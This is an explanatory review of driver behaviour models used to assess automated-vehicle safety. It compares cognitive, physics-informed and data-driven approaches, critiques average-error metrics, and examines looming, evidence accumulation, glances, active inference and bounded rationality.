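# Cognitive, physics-informed and data-driven driver models: which predicts dangerous human driving, and the argument from bounded rationality

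## What driver models are for and why averages can mislead

A driver model is a program that predicts what a human driver would do in a given situation, such as how hard to brake, when to change lane, or whether to take a gap at a junction. Traffic engineers have used these models for decades to study flow and congestion. Developers of automated vehicles also need them because fatal crashes are too rare per kilometre for road testing alone to establish that a vehicle is safe. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an estimate from German accident statistics that a developer would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that an automated vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers. Much of the testing is therefore done in simulation, where the results depend on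 how the simulated drivers behave. A simulation in which drivers never look away from the road, for example, cannot test how the automated vehicle copes with distracted drivers.

### Three uses

An automated car about to turn across oncoming traffic has to estimate, many times in a few seconds, whether the approaching driver will slow down. Every automated car on the road makes such predictions on board in some form. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes a large learned model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and, among other things, predicts what other road users will do next. The large versions of this model are too big to run in a car in real time, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones that can.

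Waymo also derives a simulator from the same large model and uses it to train and test its driving software. Driver models, which engineers call simulated agents, serve as the surrounding traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains why replaying recorded traffic instead causes problems. Once the vehicle under test departs from what the original car did, the replayed cars stay on their recorded paths and look much more aggressive than real people. Agents that follow simple rules err the other way, and the paper describes those using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as overly accommodating. The IDM is a standard equation that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. An automated vehicle tested among such agents would learn that everyone makes room. Regulators may eventually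 use simulated driving tests to decide whether a vehicle is safe to deploy, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, argues that simulators should be proven realistic first.

A driver model can also serve as the human standard that an automated vehicle must match or beat. Testers run the same emergency with the automated vehicle and with this reference driver, then compare whether each one crashes. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already uses models of this kind. Waymo (2026) uses one called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology, to assess how well its vehicles avoid collisions. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD.

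A model that suits one of these uses can be wrong for another. A simulated agent should make the mistakes that people make, about as often as people make them. A reference driver should instead drive like a careful and competent person, because a vehicle that only matched a distracted driver would not be acceptable.

### Three families

The steps of a cognitive model represent human perception, attention, decision and movement. When a simulated driver glances down at the navigation screen just as the car ahead brakes, the driver gets no information about the braking until they look up and see the image of the car growing. Evidence of danger then builds up until it triggers a response, and the foot needs time to reach the pedal. These steps explain why the driver brakes late. ReD is a cognitive model that simulates how a driver updates beliefs about other road users, how surprise accumulates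 as events depart from those beliefs, and which evasive manoeuvre the driver then selects.

A physics-informed model suits a queue moving off from a traffic light. Each driver waits for a gap to open, accelerates, and eases off as the gap settles, and an equation such as IDM describes most of this behaviour. The modeller either builds the equation into a neural network or adds a penalty during training when the network's predictions depart from it. The network learns from recordings whatever the equation misses. The constraints on vehicle motion or traffic flow should prevent the model from predicting, for instance, that two cars occupy the same space.

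A data-driven model learns from recorded driving and needs few assumptions about how people work. Suppose a car approaches a junction with no indicator on. A neural network trained on a very large number of recorded approaches assigns probabilities to a left turn, a right turn and carrying straight on, with a path for each. If drivers in the recordings tend to drift towards the kerb before turning right, the network can pick that up even if nobody thought to look for it.

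These three categories overlap, since modellers also fit cognitive models to data and a physics-informed network is by definition a learned model. They differ mainly in how much the modeller assumes beforehand, and about what. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between cognitive models, which represent the internal processes that produce behaviour, and "predictive" models, which reproduce the behaviour without necessarily representing those processes.

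### Displacement error

The usual way to score a prediction is to measure how far it lies from what happened. If $y_t$ is the car's actual position at time step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted position, and $T$ the number of steps, the average displacement error is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert_2$$

where the double bars denote straight-line distance. A benchmark then averages this figure over thousands of recorded scenes. Final displacement error, a common companion, counts only the last step.

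Averaging over time and then over scenes can make a dangerous error look small. For example, an eight-second prediction might be perfect for seven seconds and four metres off throughout the last one, which can be the difference between stopping behind a car and hitting it. The ADE for that scene is 0.5 m. If this error occurs in 3% of scenes and the predictions for the others are perfect, the benchmark average is 1.5 cm.

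*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined what such numbers leave out, using three learned prediction models and recorded traffic from two American highways, US101 and I80. RMSE, the root mean square error, is similar to ADE but gives large misses more weight. One network had the lowest RMSE at every horizon, with 4.5 m at five seconds against 5.6 m and 6.2 m for the other two. It also predicted the fewest "courtesy" lane changes, in which a driver on the highway moves over to let a merging car in. All three models reproduced almost perfectly the simplest regularity, that the car with a clear lead reaches the merging point first. None reproduced the human tendency on US101 to change lane more often when a merging conflict lay five seconds ahead. That human effect is modest, reaching statistical significance at only one look-back time and on only one of the highways. All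 three models are also old by now, so the mismatch between the error ranking and the behaviour is the more durable result.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Displacement error is used in open-loop testing, which scores a model's predictions against a fixed recording that its outputs cannot change. In closed-loop testing, the model drives. If it drifts towards the edge of the lane, its next decision starts from there, so small errors can compound as they do on a road.

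A survey of learned planners, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop testing examines a model only in situations that a human expert got into, never in those that the model's own driving would create. It often penalises a good alternative, such as passing a cyclist a moment later than the recorded driver did, and the other cars usually do not react to what the model does. Closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator's physics, neither of which appears in a recording.

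*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) used published results to measure the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes whose driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Across seven planners, displacement error showed no significant rank correlation with that score (−0.36, p = 0.43). The planner with the smallest displacement error, 0.73 m, had the second-worst driving score, about 38 out of 100, while the planner with the best score, about 66, had an error of 0.92 m. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation. But NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving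 score across eight planners. The disagreement therefore comes partly from using displacement as the measure and only partly from open-loop testing. The gap may be harder to close in dangerous events, since *LaWanle* (2026) points to closed-loop tests of safety-critical events in which strong open-loop performance did not carry over.

A driving score is also of limited use here because it rewards good driving, while a faithful model of people must sometimes drive badly.

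### The driver who looks away

Safety-relevant variability means differences between and within drivers that change whether a crash happens. An average can miss it entirely. In an invented example, a car ahead stops, and the driver behind has 2.0 s to respond before a collision becomes unavoidable. In 97% of such events the driver is watching and responds in 1.0 s, and in the other 3% the driver is looking away and responds in 2.5 s. The mean response time is 0.97 × 1.0 + 0.03 × 2.5 = 1.045 s, so a model that always used the mean would predict no collisions, although 3% of these events end in one.

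A model that always predicts this mean is wrong by 0.045 s in most cases and by 1.455 s in a few, which comes to 0.087 s on average. As a forecast of response times that looks excellent. It also predicts no collisions at all, because 1.045 s is well inside the limit, when in fact 3% of the events end in one. Two other models make the problem plainer:

| Model | Average error | Collisions predicted | Collisions in fact |
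|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the mean, 1.045 s | 0.087 s | 0% | 3% |
| Always predicts 1.0 s | 0.045 s | 0% | 3% |
| Draws 1.0 s or 2.5 s at random, in the true proportions | 0.087 s | 3% | 3% |

The model with the right collision rate ties with the mean predictor, and the model that assumes nobody ever looks away beats both. Average error gives a developer no reason to prefer the only one of the three that would be of use in a crash simulation. (As a reference driver, the model that always responds in 1.0 s might be just what a tester wants.)

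The example shows a problem with predicting a mean and scoring by average distance, not with learning itself. A learned model that outputs a whole distribution could in principle capture the 3%, and many current ones output distributions. Montali and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that matches the full distribution of human behaviour. Their challenge simulates 32 futures for each scene and scores agents by how probable the real recording is among them.

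Scoring by probability helps, but only partly. Suppose a model puts late responses at 1% when the true rate is 3%. Its average log loss, the standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happened, is 0.148, against 0.135 for the true distribution. The score is only a tenth worse, yet the model predicts two thirds fewer collisions. Composite scores can also mislead because they blend rare events with everything else. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results on the Waymo challenge, whose overall realism score combines nine measures such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and collisions. A network trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest score, 0.755, but collided more often than two agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The higher-scoring of those two agents reached 0.725.

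A network trained only on the movements of cars could learn the 3% figure from enough recordings, but it would not show why the figure is 3%, because it would have no separate variable for looking away. If a new touchscreen doubled the time drivers spend with their eyes off the road, a modeller with a cognitive model could change the glance behaviour and compute the effect. A modeller with a data-driven model would need new recordings, or inputs that show where drivers look. Whether cognitive models compute such effects correctly is an empirical question.

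### The claim under examination

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, April 2026) surveys cognitive, physics-informed and data-driven methods and concludes that the first two offer value that purely data-driven approaches "cannot replicate". This conclusion has three parts, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

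Rahmani and colleagues give three arguments for theory-based methods. First, they argue that these methods predict the variability and failures that matter most for safety, while purely data-driven agents cannot predict errors such as inattention, misjudgement and overload. Second, parameters such as reaction time and risk tolerance have psychological or physical meaning, which they say allows principled transfer across populations and scenarios. Third, they say these methods capture bounded rationality, meaning that people make good-enough or best-possible choices with limited information, time and mental capacity. In their view, this separates human driving from the optimising behaviour of automated systems.

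The claim covers both cognitive and physics-informed models, but they do not support it equally. According to the survey, physics-informed methods constrain which movements are physically plausible. An equation for following distance has no term for a glance at a phone, so the argument about inattention depends on the cognitive models.

Rahmani and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the approach they favour. Cognitive architectures, the most complete models of human information processing, need hand-written rules and run in simplified environments. Researchers typically estimate the parameters from small laboratory samples, which give only weak support for claims that the models transfer between populations. The survey also covers only a selection of 7 to 15 representative papers per category and does not directly compare the three families on the same crashes.

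The paper's wording also shifts, from "cannot replicate" in the section on cognitive and physics-informed methods to capabilities that purely data-driven approaches "currently lack" in the closing discussion. The first wording is a claim about what is possible in principle, and a single data-driven model would refute it by reproducing human failures at the right rates in conditions absent from its training data. The second is a weaker claim about the state of the field in early 2026, which better data or larger networks could make out of date.

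## The case for cognitive models: late responses and missed hazards have causes

Many crashes happen when ordinary events coincide. For example, a driver checks a mirror for a second and a half, as drivers do many times on every trip, just as the car ahead brakes. Either event alone is harmless. A model trained on recordings can reproduce the crash only if the recordings include this combination or something close to it. A cognitive model needs only measurements of how long people look away, how fast the image of the car ahead must grow before they notice it, and how they respond once they have. Researchers can take these measurements without anyone crashing. The simulation then produces a crash whenever the events coincide, even if the data contained no example of that error.

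The case for cognitive models depends on their mechanisms being real, because calling a crash "human error" doesn't explain it. Svärd (2023), in *Computational driver behavior models for vehicle safety applications*, cites studies that identify human error as the leading factor in about 90% of road accidents, but that figure is consistent with almost any theory of how drivers fail.

### Looming

Drivers see the image of the car ahead grow as the gap closes, but they cannot see its distance or speed directly. Engineers and psychologists call the image's rate of growth looming, and the review *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes it as apparently the primary alerting signal for human drivers and other animals.

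A car of width $w$ at distance $d$ fills an angle $\theta = 2\arctan(w/2d)$ at the driver's eye. When the car is much further away than it is wide, this is very nearly $w/d$. If the gap shrinks at closing speed $v$, differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \frac{w\,v}{d^{2}}$$

The squared distance matters most here. For a car 1.8 m wide, closing at 5 m/s from 80 m away, looming is 1.8 × 5 / 80² = 0.0014 radians per second. Hoffmann and Mortimer's experiments of the 1990s put the rate at which people begin to judge closing speed at about 0.003 rad/s. The car reaches that value at √(9 / 0.003) ≈ 55 m, so for the first five seconds of the approach a driver who is looking straight at it may not notice that the gap is closing. There are still 11 s left before a collision, which is plenty. Other cases are less comfortable:

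| Vehicle ahead | Closing speed | Distance when looming reaches 0.003 rad/s | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 5 m/s | 55 m | 11.0 s |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 5 m/s | 37 m | 7.3 s |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 30 m/s | 134 m | 4.5 s |

Detection distance grows only with the square root of closing speed, so a driver who approaches a hazard faster has less time to respond after noticing it. A model containing this one equation predicts late responses to narrow vehicles and to stationary traffic on fast roads, without needing recordings of either.

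It also predicts that the delay between a hazard's start and the driver's response will vary widely. The study *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* used a laboratory version of an earlier test-track experiment in which a lead car 20 m or 40 m ahead slowed at 0.7 m/s² without showing brake lights. Participants pressed a key when they saw the car coming closer. For a car 1.8 m wide, the equation predicts that looming reaches 0.003 rad/s after about 0.9 s if the car starts 20 m ahead and about 3.2 s if it starts 40 m ahead. A driver who is equally alert in both cases would therefore have very different "reaction times" to the same braking.

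Real drivers use more than looming. They see brake lights, and they know that a queue at a motorway exit is probably standing still. A fixed detection threshold is a simplification too, because people differ in how soon they notice the same image growing, and the same person varies from one occasion to the next.

### Evidence accumulation

An accumulation model explains this spread by treating the decision to respond as a process that takes time. Noisy evidence of danger adds up until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then acts. The standard version is the drift-diffusion model, whose equation is

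$$dE = r\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

where $E$ is the evidence gathered so far, $r$ is the drift, or the average rate at which evidence arrives, and $dt$ is a short interval of time. The last term is random noise, a fresh draw at every instant from a process known as Brownian motion, with strength $\sigma$. For a choice between two actions, such as taking a gap or waiting, there are two thresholds and the first one reached decides. Braking needs only one threshold, $a$, and the model then predicts when the driver brakes. Modellers usually add a fixed time for the eye's signal to reach the brain and the foot to reach the pedal.

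Symmetrical noise produces skewed response times. Suppose the threshold is 1 and evidence arrives at an average rate of 1 per second. If the rate happens to be 1.5, the driver responds at 0.67 s, a third of a second early, but if it happens to be 0.5, the driver responds at 2 s, a second late. Response times cannot fall below zero but can be very long, so their distribution has a long right tail.

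With constant drift, the mean response time is $a/r$ and the variance is $a\sigma^2/r^3$. If $a = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the most common response time is about 0.7 s, the mean is 1.0 s, and about 5% of responses take longer than 2 s. The drift has a plain meaning, and it might halve in fog or when the driver sees the car ahead only from the corner of an eye. Halving it, with $a$ and $\sigma$ unchanged, doubles the mean to 2 s and raises the share of responses later than 2 s from 5% to 37%.

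The evidence seldom stays constant in traffic. Most models of braking make the drift depend on looming, which rises steeply as a collision approaches, so they predict fewer very late responses in urgent situations. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Of the seven that compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold, five favoured accumulation and one found a partial improvement. The other, on pedestrians crossing in front of yielding cars, favoured the threshold.

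The five favourable studies give decent support for the mechanism, but less than their number suggests. Two of them analysed the same data, and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. Only three of the five fitted both kinds of model to the same observations. Accumulation models are also not clearly better at predicting behaviour in general. In one of the reviewed braking studies, a statistical regression did better. An early model that accumulated looming braked too soon behind stationary vehicles, where the simple threshold suggests people should brake late.

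In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) studied drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. Drivers were more likely to go when the gap was larger. Their response times also increased with the time the oncoming car would take to arrive, but not with its distance. A drift-diffusion model accounted for the decisions. A model that predicts only choices could not represent this difference in timing.

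Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios*, tested 58 drivers in three simulated emergencies. Eighteen crashed when a vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s², 12 when a car swerved around a stationary obstacle, and 2 when a car cut in. According to Bontje and colleagues, the drift-diffusion model built from this experiment avoided its simulated collisions, so adding an evidence accumulator does not by itself make a model fail as people do.

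### Glances off the road

Evidence cannot build up normally while the driver is looking at something else. The best record of the effects comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive their own cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The largest when it was conducted, part of the American research programme SHRP 2, followed more than 3,000 drivers and recorded over a million hours of video. The National Academies report *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) used an early portion of these data to examine rear-end conflicts, including 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes.

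Looking away from the road mattered most between three seconds and one second before impact. Compared with watching the road throughout that window, looking away throughout it multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.9. Almost all drivers look away at some point in 12 s, and the crashes differed in when they did so. Only 9% of the drivers who crashed had watched the road for the full 12 s beforehand, but the share was only 12% in matched stretches of uneventful driving.

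In the National Academies report, drivers who crashed usually looked away just before the gap began to close and looked back too late. The report calls this a "perfect mismatch" between the last glance and the rate at which the situation changed. Most of the glances that led to crashes lasted less than 2 s.

A worked example shows how the same glance can be safe or disastrous. Two cars travel at 25 m/s, 25 m apart. The car in front brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, and the driver behind can brake at 8 m/s². To stop in time, this driver must start braking within 1.5 s of the car ahead. Suppose the driver looks at a phone for 1.8 s and brakes 0.42 s after looking up. If the glance began 0.8 s before the lead car braked, the driver looks up 1.0 s into the braking, brakes at 1.42 s and stops about 2.5 m short. If the glance began at the very moment the lead car braked, the driver brakes at 2.22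 s and hits it with a speed difference of about 12 m/s, or 42 km/h. (The example assumes full braking at once, which flatters the driver in both cases.)

The 0.42 s is a measured average. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) combined the SHRP 2 events with others from cars, trucks and buses, for a total of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency as looming divided by the visual angle of the car ahead, which is roughly one over the time to collision. A value of 0.2 per second means about five seconds to impact at the current closing speed. In 142 of the events they could analyse, urgency was already above this value when the driver looked back at the road. All but one of these drivers braked within a second.

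Drivers who were already watching when urgency reached 0.2 per second varied more in their responses. Two thirds braked within the following second, 16% had braked earlier, and 18% took longer. Measured as a looming rate, the same cut-off was about 0.02 rad/s, several times what people need to detect an approach. Drivers seem to notice a closing gap and carry on for a while, since most closing gaps resolve themselves.

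Markkula and colleagues found that drivers respond quickly to looming once they can see it, which undermines the usual picture of distracted drivers as slow to react. The delay comes earlier, from where the driver was looking and how slowly the hazard's image grew. Earlier reviews gave 1.5 s as the typical time to brake for a surprise, counted from the start of the hazard. A model with a single reaction-time distribution would be too slow in urgent events and too fast in gradual ones.

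The 2016 study included only crashes and near-crashes, a serious limitation noted in the paper. It left out people who braked early and gently in similar situations, so the data can show what late responses look like but not how often drivers respond late. The study also excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach.

Phone use in the SHRP 2 sample gives the glance account some unexpected support. Texting multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.6, while talking on a phone cut them to about a tenth, and none of the crashes involved a phone conversation. If mental load were the main problem, talking should have been harmful too. The National Academies report favours the explanation that drivers on a call still look away, but mostly at mirrors and other traffic instead of at objects in the car, and that these glances are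 less likely to coincide with sudden braking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the sample had so few crashes and only rear-end events. A conversation could well do more harm at a red light, where drivers don't rely on looming to notice the signal.

Even glances at mirrors can come at a bad time. *Factors that Influence Drivers' Responses to Slower-Moving or Stopped Lead Vehicles* found that many drivers, whether or not they crashed, glanced at their mirrors just before looming reached the threshold. A simulation in which drivers look away only when misbehaving would leave out these cases.

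Modellers have begun to include glances in evidence accumulation models. Svärd fitted a braking model of this type, with several extensions for gaze, to real crashes and near-crashes. The fit improved when looming still counted during off-road glances but with less weight, as we would expect if drivers pick up some of it in peripheral vision. In a driving simulator, drivers who looked further away from the road ahead braked later and missed more events.

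To simulate glances realistically, a model needs some account of when drivers think it is safe to look away, as well as how long they look away. Drivers in the SHRP 2 events mostly did not look away while a gap was already closing, so a simulation that timed glances without regard to the traffic would create too many crashes.

### Cognitive architectures and the second task

Cognitive architectures represent the mind as a set of parts that different tasks must share. The best known in driving research is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which has separate modules for vision, memory and movement, and a central store of if-then rules that coordinates them. The modules can work at the same time, but only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes about a twentieth of a second. Two tasks that both need the eyes, or both need a rule, have to take turns.

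In the 2000s the computer scientist Dario Salvucci built a driver model in ACT-R. It steers using a near point on the road, which shows the car's position in the lane, and a far point, which shows where the road is going. Between steering corrections it checks the surrounding traffic and decides whether to change lane. Because ACT-R runs its rules one at a time, the model corrects its steering at intervals, as people do, rather than continuously.

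Cognitive models can also predict how a second task affects driving. A modeller can write ACT-R rules for dialling a phone number, test them on people sitting at a desk, and then run them with the driving rules. Each digit that needs a look at the keypad delays the next steering correction. At 30 m/s, a car whose heading is half a degree off drifts sideways by about 0.26 m every second. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Two seconds of dialling without a steering correction uses up more than half of that, and a little over three seconds puts a wheel on the line. The model therefore predicts that drivers will weave more with a phone that demands longer looks, before anyone has driven with it.

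The prediction depends on every assumption in the two sets of rules. The modeller has to decide how often the simulated driver switches back to the road, and real drivers switch at different points depending on the traffic and how much they want to finish the other task. If the modeller chooses the switching rule after seeing how drivers behave, the model describes distraction instead of predicting it.

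### Active inference

Active inference is one way to model when a driver should look. In this theory from computational neuroscience, people act both to bring about the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied it to driving in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*.

The simulated driver holds beliefs, which are probabilities over things it cannot be sure of, such as whether a pedestrian stands behind a parked bus. It also has preferences, written as a probability distribution over observations. Observations the driver wants, such as a speed near the limit, get a high probability, and a collision gets a very low one. At every step the driver imagines various plans over the next four seconds, scores each one, and carries out the first action of the best. The score is the expected free energy, $G$, and lower is better:

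$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(s,o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $o$ stands for the observations that may follow from it, and $s$ is the true state of the world, which the driver cannot see directly. $Q$ stands for the driver's beliefs and $P(o)$ for the driver's preferences. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything the driver thinks might happen under the plan.

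The first term contains the pragmatic value. For each observation that might follow, the driver takes the logarithm of its preferred probability. A collision has a tiny preferred probability, so its logarithm is strongly negative, and the minus sign in front turns this into a large penalty for a plan that might lead to one. The second term contains the epistemic value, which is the value of gaining information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the driver's beliefs after an observation differ from those before it, so a plan expected to change those beliefs a great deal scores well.

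When a driver is thinking of moving into the next lane and gives even odds that a car is there, a clear look in the mirror is worth 0.69 units of information. If the driver is already 95% sure that the lane is empty, the same look is worth 0.20. If rain on the mirror makes the look reliable only four times in five, it is worth 0.19 at even odds. Pragmatic and epistemic value are measured in the same units, so the driver can weigh a look in the mirror directly against progress along the road.

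This gives a cause for badly timed glances. While a driver reads a message, uncertainty about the road ahead grows, and so does the value of looking back. A driver who believes that the car in front will keep its speed becomes uncertain slowly and can read for longer. That belief is nearly always right, but when it is wrong, the glance is a mistake, even though it was reasonable given what the driver knew. The SHRP 2 findings fit this account, since drivers there timed their glances by what they expected and crashed when those expectations were wrong. Much older experiments by Senders and colleagues, which Engström and colleagues take as a forerunner, also fit. Drivers in those experiments wore a visor that blocked their view from time to time. They drove more slowly when the blackouts were longer, and chose shorter blackouts when they had to drive faster.

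Engström and colleagues ran their model in two situations: passing an object that hides part of the road, and dividing attention between the road and a phone. The same scoring rule produced human-like caution in both. This shows that the idea can work in driving, but it is weaker evidence than a test against crash records. Active inference is also so flexible that a modeller can find beliefs and preferences that would make almost any behaviour the best choice. A test could therefore prove the theory wrong only if the modeller fixes those beliefs and preferences in advance.

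### Joining the theories

An obvious objection to cognitive models is that each covers a single situation or measurement. Looming models cover rear-end conflicts, many drift-diffusion models cover one decision at one junction, and ACT-R works best when a driver is doing two things at once. Real traffic mixes these situations, so a simulation needs one driver who can follow, merge, yield and be distracted, which a set of separate models does not provide.

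Several groups have tried to model different aspects of driving together. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) deals with pairs of drivers merging on a highway. Most earlier models described only who goes first, how much room drivers leave, or how they use the pedals. This model covers all three, lets the two drivers communicate through their movements, and does not assume that they are rational.

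The most ambitious attempt is *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It starts from five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians who want the same bit of road. Drivers who are yielding sometimes brake harder than they need to, which signals that the pedestrian can go, and drivers who are not yielding sometimes speed up to make that clear. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car, both when it is yielding and when it is not (counted as two behaviours). When a car does yield, they often start crossing before it has stopped.

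The team then asked how much psychology a model needs to produce all five behaviours. The simplest version, in which each road user valued possible actions by looking half a second ahead, produced only two across the whole range of plausible settings. Adding a theory of mind, so that each road user reasoned about the other's intentions, produced the pedestrian's hesitation before a car that was not yielding, but neither of the driver's signals. A driver who looks only half a second ahead cannot foresee that braking harder now would persuade a pedestrian to move.

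When the simulated driver could also value the longer future, both signals appeared, although drivers sped up less than real ones do. In this version, the pedestrian no longer hesitated in front of a non-yielding car, but adding noise to perception restored the hesitation. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate a car's arrival time as to underestimate it, but an underestimate leads only to a short wait, while an overestimate could lead to being hit. Symmetric errors in perception therefore produce a skewed spread of values, and the pedestrian slows down. To match the timing of crossings by 60 people in a virtual-reality experiment, the model also needed evidence accumulation and a perceptual system that combines noisy glimpses into a best estimate. The finished model also predicted who would go first in a further experiment.

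The simpler versions of the model failed at every setting the team tried. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because any model with enough adjustable parameters can fit one set of data. The result also answers the complaint about scope, because the theories worked together when applied to traffic, even though they came from separate laboratories and most had been developed for abstract tasks. The team does not claim that the brain works this way, since an entirely different set of mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. Some settings of the model also left a road user standing still indefinitely.

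This answer is only partial, because modelling five behaviours between one car and one pedestrian required one of the largest combinations of psychological theory yet attempted. Markkula and colleagues write that mechanistic modelling "is approaching its limits here". They call machine-learned models the natural alternative for simulating traffic in general, though they share the doubts about training on displacement error.

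None of the five behaviours was a crash, either. The simulated road users see each other imperfectly but never look away, so the model that goes furthest towards joining the theories leaves out the mechanism with the strongest crash evidence. The team suggests that building its assumptions into an architecture such as ACT-R could help to model distraction, but would make the model even more complex.

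## The argument that drivers are boundedly rational

Looming, glances and evidence accumulation are separate mechanisms, and a modeller who wants one driver for every situation has to join them by hand. The theory of bounded rationality suggests a shortcut. If the modeller states what drivers want and what limits they work under, much of their behaviour should follow, including their mistakes. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the theory in the 1950s as an alternative to the perfectly rational decision-maker of economics. For driving, the argument goes like this:

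1. Drivers pursue goals, mainly to arrive soon and unhurt.
2. They do so with noisy senses, divided attention and often only a second or two to decide.
3. A model of a perfect optimiser leaves these limits out, so it predicts too few errors.
4. A model that adds random noise to perfect choices can predict enough errors, but it puts them in the wrong places, because real errors cluster where information is poor or time is short.
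5. A model that predicts when drivers fail must therefore represent the limits themselves.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, but they don't fully support the conclusion. They count against models that optimise or add crude noise, and a network trained on recorded driving does neither. It imitates what drivers did, including their errors, and with enough examples it could reproduce those errors in the right situations without representing any human limit. Rahmani and colleagues contrast bounded human driving with the optimising behaviour of automated systems. That contrast is a good reason not to use an automated vehicle's driving software as a stand-in for a person, but it is a weaker objection to a model trained to copy people.

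### Satisficing

Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they go through their options until they find one that is good enough. A driver waiting to turn out of a side road sees a series of gaps in the traffic, $g_1, g_2, \ldots$, and takes the first one for which

$$g_n \ge A_n$$

where $A_n$ is the aspiration level, the shortest gap the driver will accept at that point. Simon expected people to lower their aspirations when a search goes badly.

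Suppose cars pass at random, one every 5 s on average, and the turn takes 4.5 s. A driver who insists on a gap of at least 6 s accepts 30% of gaps. If a long wait lowers the driver's aspiration level to 4 s, the driver accepts 45%, but about one in ten of those is too short for the turn. The model therefore predicts errors after long waits on busy roads. On a quiet road, the same driver would have turned before the aspiration level fell.

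Records of accepted gaps alone cannot show that drivers satisfice. A perfect optimiser who dislikes waiting would also take the first gap above some threshold, and would lower that threshold if delay mattered more.

### Softmax choice and quantal response

The softmax rule keeps the idea that people prefer better actions but lets them choose worse ones some of the time. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, its probability is

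$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the driver almost always picks the best action, and at very high values all actions become equally likely.

Softmax makes serious errors rarer than minor ones, which is sensible for most decisions but a problem for modelling crashes. Suppose braking behind a stopping car is worth 10 units more than not braking, and drivers fail to brake in time in 3% of cases. Softmax can match that rate only with a temperature of about 2.9. At that temperature, a driver choosing between two lanes whose values differ by 1 unit would pick the worse lane 41% of the time. The model can therefore produce a few disastrous errors only by making its driver err often in minor decisions. This is the clearest support for the fourth premise.

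A modeller can avoid the problem by putting the error in the driver's beliefs instead of the choice. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes simulated agents that use softmax but calculate the value of each action from a faulty memory. A driver might check the mirror, remember an empty lane and move over five seconds later into a car that has since arrived. Moving over was a good choice given the driver's outdated belief. Such a driver can handle ordinary decisions well and still make a very dangerous mistake.

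Quantal response equilibrium extends softmax to two drivers whose best actions depend on each other. Driver $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i U_i(a,\,p_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda_i U_i(b,\,p_{-i})}}$$

where $U_i$ is the driver's expected payoff, $p_{-i}$ stands for the other driver's choice probabilities, and a higher $\lambda_i$ means more rational choice. As $\lambda_i$ grows, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each driver makes the best possible response to the other.

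In a simple game between a driver turning left and an oncoming driver, each gains 1 by going while the other waits, gets 0 by waiting, and loses 10 if both go. In one Nash equilibrium, the oncoming driver always goes and the turning driver always waits, so they never conflict. In the corresponding quantal response equilibrium with $\lambda = 1$, both go in roughly one encounter in 1,500, but the oncoming driver goes only 73% of the time, so most of the predicted errors are needless hesitation.

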